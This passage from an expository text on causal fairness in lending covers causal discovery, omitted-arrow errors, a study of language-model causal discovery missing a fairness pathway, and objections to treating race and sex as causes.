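The arrows into a lender's decision are easy to justify if the lender uses a written formula, because it then knows exactly which variables influence the decision. The lender knows much less about what influences an applicant's next score, which may depend on employers, landlords and the applicant's health. Experts can propose the arrows into that score, or researchers can use causal discovery algorithms, which search for graphs that fit the patterns in a dataset.

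Data alone usually leave several graphs standing. Suppose that people with steady jobs have less debt, but that jobs and debt are unrelated among people with the same savings. Three graphs fit this pattern:

job → savings → debt
job ← savings ← debt
job ← savings → debt

Finding people jobs would reduce their debt only if the first graph is correct. More records would not help to choose among these graphs. The records are evidence against job → savings ← debt, however, because that graph implies that jobs and debt are unrelated in the population as a whole.

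Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Discovery algorithms often return the whole class, drawing a line without an arrowhead wherever an arrow's direction differs between graphs in the class. The analyst needs background knowledge or stronger assumptions about the equations to choose one graph.

Many algorithms also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are never unrelated merely because two effects cancel out. Discrimination can violate this assumption, as in the earlier salary example, where women's better performance cancelled out the company's bias in favour of men and left sex and salary unrelated overall. A standard algorithm would leave out the arrow from sex to salary. It would also conclude that salary influences performance, because sex and salary are related among people who perform equally well. A bank that sets group thresholds to achieve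 demographic parity deliberately creates the same kind of cancellation.

Dates remove some of the ambiguity. If the records cover jobs in 2023, savings in 2024 and debts in 2025, job → savings → debt is the only one of the three graphs above that remains possible. Discovery methods for time series typically test which earlier variables help predict a later one, given the rest of the recorded past. If the functions stay the same in every round, as in the Fair-MDP, the analyst can pool the rounds and learn a single set of arrows.

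Time order can't rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose credit scores fall after loan refusals. The refusals may have caused the fall, or loan officers may have refused people they knew were about to lose their jobs, and the job losses then lowered the scores. The refusal comes first in both cases. If the lender keeps only annual records, dates also can't settle the direction of an arrow between two things that changed in the same year.

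### Fair predictions from a partly known graph

In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) train predictors without first determining the direction of every arrow. They start with an equivalence class of graphs learned from data and discard any graph that contradicts background knowledge. Their criterion, interventional fairness, allows some features as legitimate grounds for a decision, such as strength for a construction job. If an intervention sets those features to given values, changing the sensitive attribute must not change the distribution of predictions.

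A designer could satisfy this criterion by using only the legitimate features and any others that the sensitive attribute does not affect in any of the remaining graphs. But this discards useful information, so Zuo and colleagues let the predictor use every feature and penalise unfairness during training. Because the designer controls the predictor, they know the arrows into the prediction even when they do not know some of the others.

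Whether the designer can calculate the penalty depends on which arrows are uncertain. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady job and treats savings as a legitimate ground. Group membership affects both, but nobody knows whether savings help people find jobs or jobs help people save.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high savings | 75% | 25% |
| Share of high savers with a job | 80% | 75% |
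| Share of low savers with a job | 40% | 35% |
| Share of everyone with a job | 70% | 45% |

If savings influence jobs, giving everyone the same savings would reduce the gap in approval rates to 5 percentage points. If jobs influence savings, the same intervention would not affect jobs, and the gap would stay at 25 points. The partly known graph therefore does not determine how unfair the rule is by this criterion, though it does determine the total effect of group membership on approval, which is 25 points in either case.

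The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, because discovery algorithms perform poorly when either is present. A lender's repayment records violate the second assumption, since they include only people who received loans. The criterion also concerns interventions on a population, so it does not establish how the lender would have treated a particular applicant if she had belonged to another group.

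### How an omitted arrow produces a confident zero

Omitting an arrow can distort an estimate more than being unsure which way an arrow points. Suppose that belonging to group 1 raises a person's savings by 10 units on average, and each unit raises their credit score by half a point. The effect of group membership through savings is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. If an analyst's graph has no arrow from group to savings and no other route from group to score, the estimated effect is zero. Both ends of the 95% interval are also zero, whether the sample contains 100 people or 10 million, because the software never estimates the missing coefficient.

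Readers can normally tell that an estimate from a small sample is unreliable because its interval is wide, but an omitted arrow produces no such sign. In this example, the analyst could find the mistake by comparing the two groups' average savings, which the graph implies are equal. The earlier finding that COMPAS is counterfactually fair by race also depended on omitting a route.

In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested whether causal discovery methods could recover the one path on which a fairness conclusion depends. They used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease, with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. They estimated this effect as −0.572 (95% interval −0.695 to −0.440) from 100 simulated patients.

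Four classical algorithms (GES, PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA-linear) learned a graph from the patients' data. The other three methods prompted a language model, GPT-4o mini, for a graph using only the variables' names and descriptions. Pairwise querying prompts the model about two variables at a time. Breadth-first search prompts it for the variables that have no causes, and then for what each variable affects. The researchers' own method, GoT-CD, uses the model to generate three complete graphs, merge the best two, and edit the result.

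The researchers ran each language-model method five times. They fitted linear equations to every graph and recorded whether the estimated effect of sex was negative (the correct answer), positive or indistinguishable from zero.

| Method | Runs | Runs with the true route | Runs with the correct verdict | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise querying | 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.604 to 0.520 |
| Breadth-first search | 5 | 2 | 2 | −0.782 to 0 |
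| GoT-CD | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.053 |
| GES | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.843 |
| PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA-linear | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method reliably recovered the true route from sex to the test score. The verdict was wrong in 12 of the 15 language-model runs and for three of the four classical algorithms. The fourth, GES, was right only by luck. Its graph contained nine routes from sex to the test score, with absolute effects that added up to about seven times the reference effect. The effect along the true route had the wrong sign, but the other routes outweighed it and made the total negative.

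GoT-CD failed every time, although its graphs were the most accurate of the three language-model methods on average. Its mean F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of proposed arrows that are correct, was 0.69, compared with 0.65 for breadth-first search and 0.59 for pairwise querying. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume barely lowers the score, because it is only one of 19 arrows, but removes the whole effect. GPT-4o mini included this arrow in one of its 15 initial graphs. The merged graph in that run kept the arrow, but the model deleted it in the final edit, when prompted to remove weakly justified arrows.

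Pairwise querying wrongly added a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of its five runs, and in one run the estimated effect had the wrong sign. GoT-CD typically fails by leaving sex with no arrows at all, which Nagesh and colleagues consider easier to guard against because a reader can see it. They suggest that the final edit should retain arrows that start at protected attributes unless the model outputs a reason to delete them.

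The study covers one route in simulated data, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But a graph produced by any method can score well overall and still lack an arrow that a fairness conclusion depends on. An auditor should therefore check each route behind that conclusion separately.

### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

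A deeper objection is that race and sex do not belong in the graph as causes. One version is that race cannot have causal effects because nobody can manipulate a person's race. Pearl and others reply that an intervention can be well defined even if nobody can carry it out.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a different argument, which begins with modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without changing the others. In the Berkeley example, modularity implies that women's choice of department could change without changing what sex is or its direct effect on admission.

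Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this because they think patterns such as who studies mathematics are part of what sex is as a social status. They call this a constitutive relation. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes first, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. Similarly, belief in the resurrection is part of Catholicism, not an effect of it that could disappear and leave the religion otherwise unchanged. An individual Catholic may reject a doctrine or skip Mass, but if all Catholics did so, the meaning of being Catholic would change.

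They also argue that such patterns explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the decision would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes don't affect a person's place in society. It would become discrimination if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers treated them as unsuited to it. So the "direct effect" of sex is objectionable partly because of the patterns that the graph treats as separate indirect effects.

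Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say explicitly that they do not explore how to decide which features are constitutive. In lending, one could argue that lower pay is part of a group's social position, but it is harder to argue this about a missed payment last March. If only some features are constitutive, the graph could still treat the rest as effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose "constitutive diagrams", which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category, but do not explain how to estimate anything from one.

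### Categories that decisions help to create

Feedback adds a further problem. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a cycle in which society assigns people to racial categories and then separates them by neighbourhood and social position. The separated groups have unequal outcomes, which reinforce the categories. If this account is right, lenders and police forces help to maintain the categories that the Fair-MDP takes as given.

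An individual's recorded race can also change. Benthall and Haynes cite research in which people's racial classification shifted after events such as imprisonment or receiving welfare, though critics attribute the shift to measurement error. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who classified each person, when, and under what circumstances. With that information, an analyst could give the recorded category a time index and draw arrows into it from earlier decisions.

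Even well-known datasets don't record how people's race was determined. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that they asked one of the journalists behind the original COMPAS investigation how the county had determined defendants' race, and he did not know. They also warn that treating race as the cause of a disparity can distract from the institutions that produced it, which may lead to ineffective policies.

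Creager and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote about their lending model. They say the arrow from race to credit score follows the original paper and captures the statistics of the data. They accept that critics could object to treating race as a cause of social position when race is socially ascribed, and they cite both of these papers, but they leave the model as it is.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to individual counterfactuals. Their example is the claim that a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. They argue that if race consists of social relations of power, it may make no sense to change it for one person as if it were a separate trait. The claim makes the most sense if race is a biological attribute,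 a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

They overstate part of the case when they describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about them stays the same. The criterion of Kusner and colleagues fixes only the noise terms. A narrower version of the objection remains. If Nora's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others had all been different, it is unclear what the fixed noise terms would represent, or why the person who had them would still be Nora.

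### Three replies

One reply is to study perceived group membership. For example, researchers can send employers applications that are identical except for the name. The intervention happens just before the decision, so nobody has to imagine a different life for the applicant. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) attributes this approach to Greiner and Rubin, who proposed using perceived race as the treatment. It also describes a related idea from Weinberger, who treats names as signals of race.

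This isolates only the arrow from A to the decision, as changing the sex stated on an application does. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply when Kusner and colleagues make it, because researchers still need an account of what race is before they can say what someone perceives. Hanna and colleagues distinguish the race a person selects on a form from the race that others observe, and consider observed race more suitable for studying discrimination. A lender that records only applicants' own answers may therefore have the wrong variable for a study of its loan officers.

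Another reply is to model the components of race separately. Hanna and colleagues describe Sen and Wasow's proposal to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can manipulate. In the two-round lending example, belonging to group 1 added 4 points to the next score. Suppose this happens because employers pay members of group 1 an extra 10 units, and each unit of pay adds 0.4 points. The analyst can replace the arrow from A with a variable for pay and ask what would happen if employers paid both groups equally. An equal-pay law might do this without changing anyone's race.

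Kohler-Hausmann objects that manipulating one component of race could change how the others fit together. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* answers that, in an audit, the decision being studied has not happened yet, so it cannot already be part of what constitutes race, and changing it raises no problem of modularity. This argument works well for one hiring decision but is less convincing over many rounds, because earlier decisions may have become part of a group's social position by the time later ones are made.

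Benthall and Haynes suggest avoiding racial labels and instead using an algorithm to find groups that are segregated in space or in social networks. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway, and that replacing racial categories sidesteps the power that race has.

The most modest reply is to describe disparities without claiming that race caused them. This often leaves the numbers unchanged, because the total effect of group membership equals the ordinary difference between the groups' averages when nothing else in the graph influences A and no hidden factor is related to it. An analyst could report only that members of one group finish 12 points lower on average. The comparison that Deng and colleagues use to test for fair dynamics, between people with the same state and decision, can also be read as a description, but counterfactual fairness has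 no descriptive substitute.

### Questions that survive the objection

If race and sex are not separable causes, some questions lose their meaning and others need rewording:

| Question | Status if the objection holds |
|---|---|
| How would a new lending rule change each group's average score? | Unaffected |
| Would the lender decide differently if the file showed another group? | Survives as a question about the lender's use of a label |
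| Do scores rise faster in one group after the same decision? | Survives as a description |
| How much of the gap comes through lower pay? | Survives as a question about changing pay |
| Would this applicant have received a loan if she had belonged to the other group all her life? | No clear meaning |

Policy interventions still make sense even if race or sex can't be intervened on, because they change the decision rule and not the person. This is true even when the new rule gives one group a lower threshold. In the g-formula, A is a group label that determines which people's scores go into each average and which records the lender uses to predict those scores.

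Very large policies are a partial exception. A national programme that improved a group's reputation with employers could also change the function that produces the next score, and estimates based on old records would then be wrong. A single lender that moves its threshold by ten points is unlikely to have that effect.
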